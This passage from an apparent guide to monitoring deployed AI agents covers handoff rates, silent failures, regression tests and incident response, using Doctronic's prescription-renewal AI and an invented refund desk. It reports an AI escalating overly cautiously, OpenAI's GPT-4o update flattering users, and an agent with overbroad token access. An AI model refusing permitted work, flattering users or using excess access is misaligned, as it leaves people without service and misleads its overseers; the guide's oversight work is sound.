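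Announcements usually give handoffs less attention than they deserve. Doctronic has publicly reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which cites data that journalists obtained, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September. Whatever the reasons, readers can learn little from an agreement rate about what happened to the other three-quarters. The same data include 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

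A handoff can still be the right result. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that an AI system behaves reliably when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. The desk should therefore review samples of both handoffs and decisions, and count how many of the handoffs were necessary. In Doctronic's early results, physicians considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious.

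The cost per finished case should include the work people do on requests the agent can't finish. Suppose the invented desk's agent costs 0.20 per request, and clerks complete 200 of the week's 1,000 requests at a cost of 3 each. The total is 800, or 0.80 per finished case, not counting reviews. If clerks have to complete 400 requests instead, the cost per finished case rises to 1.40, even though the agent's own cost hasn't changed.

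Random sampling works best when the team samples payments and refusals separately, because a single sample would consist mostly of whichever decision is more common. Utah requires Legion to report much the same things every month: renewals accepted and denied, agreement with physicians, complaints, and adverse health outcomes.

### Silent failure

In a silent failure, the system runs normally but gives wrong answers. Ordinary software monitoring can miss this because it looks for crashes, slow responses and error messages, and there may be none. Pan, Hong and Xie give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and no individual part appears to have failed.

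Suppose the invented shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, but the policy text the agent reads still gives 30. The agent then refunds about 60 purchases a week that are too old. The payments go through and the customers are pleased.

A chart of approvals may not help either. If the desk normally approves 70% of its 1,000 weekly requests, random variation alone would move the figure between about 67% and 73% in most weeks, so 76% would be a good reason to investigate. But here approvals stay at 70% when the new policy should have brought them down to 64%, so an alarm that responds only to change would not go off.

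The desk has a better chance with known-answer requests, which it sends through the live agent each morning from a test account. One might be for a purchase made 20 days ago. The agent should now refuse it, but the check works only if someone has updated the expected answer. Whoever changes a policy should also have to update the tests that depend on it.

Missing information can also cause a silent failure. Some medicines that Doctronic's AI can renew, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. According to an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* cited by Nonalgorithmic, nothing in public materials shows that the system can access a patient's laboratory results. The article notes that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Checking whether the agent followed its rules would not reveal this problem, so a reviewer needs access to information that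 the agent lacks.

### New models, prompts and policies

Changing the model, prompt or policy can affect requests that seem unrelated, so the desk has to rerun its tests after each change. Pan, Hong and Xie count even a repair as such a change.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with a chatbot rather than an agent. It updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. Rerunning old tests would not have been enough, because none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery.

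Doctronic may face a milder version of this problem. After physicians found many of the AI's refusals overly cautious, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The earlier agreement rate would not apply to the adjusted system, because the additional approvals would come from cases the AI had previously considered doubtful.

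The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. A refund desk doesn't need a process this formal, but it should at least keep a dated record of every change and should not let a supplier replace the model without notice.

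Anthropic observes that a team without a regression set to rerun after each change waits for complaints, reproduces and fixes each fault, and hopes that nothing else has broken. Descript, whose agent edits videos, regularly runs one set of tests for quality and another for regressions.

Each past failure can become a regression test. The invented desk might turn its gift-set mistakes into a case in which a customer returns half of a discounted set. It should also add a similar case with a different right answer, such as two items bought together at full price. Otherwise, the agent could pass by treating every pair of items as a discounted set.

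A regression set will sometimes raise a false alarm. If it contains 80 cases and the agent passes each one 99.5% of the time, at least one case will fail in about 33% of runs even though nothing has changed. The desk can repeat a failed case several times before blaming the latest change, but it should not do this when the failure is a wrongful payment.

### After an incident

Suppose a clerk reviewing the weekly sample notices three refunds for purchases more than 14 days old. The desk first uses code to block the agent's payments on these older purchases and send those requests to clerks, while the agent continues with the rest. If the manager didn't yet know which requests were affected, stopping all payments would be safer. Someone also saves the transcripts and the agent's current settings before anyone tries to repair the agent.

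The desk then searches for older purchases that the agent has refunded since the policy changed, and finds 60 customers, including the three in the sample. It can still cancel the payments held in the overnight delay. The manager decides not to ask the other customers to return the money, because the shop had told them they were entitled to it.

The team then traces the transcripts to the step "Compare the purchase date with the return period" on the map. In the transcripts, the agent compared the dates correctly but used the old return period. The map lists the period as a fixed 30 days, with no named person to keep it up to date.

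Knowing the step makes it easier to decide what to correct:

- **The map** was wrong, so the team replaces the number with a reference to the current policy and names the person who may change it.
- **The tests** had the same gap, so the team adds a purchase made 13 days ago, which the agent should refund, and one made 20 days ago, which it should refuse.
- **The permissions** were adequate, because paying valid refunds is the agent's job. At PocketOS, by contrast, the agent's access to a powerful token was the main thing to correct.

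Reviewers should keep looking after they find the first fault, because one incident may involve failures at several levels. Pan, Hong and Xie sort failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's cycle of acting and checking, conduct outside its authority, and the wider network and its governance. At the desk, the outdated text was a technical fault, but it stayed in use because the manager who changed the policy was not required to tell the team that maintains the agent.

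Before the agent resumes work on late returns, the team reruns the 60 requests in the test system and then runs the whole regression set. At first, the agent only suggests actions, and a clerk carries them out.
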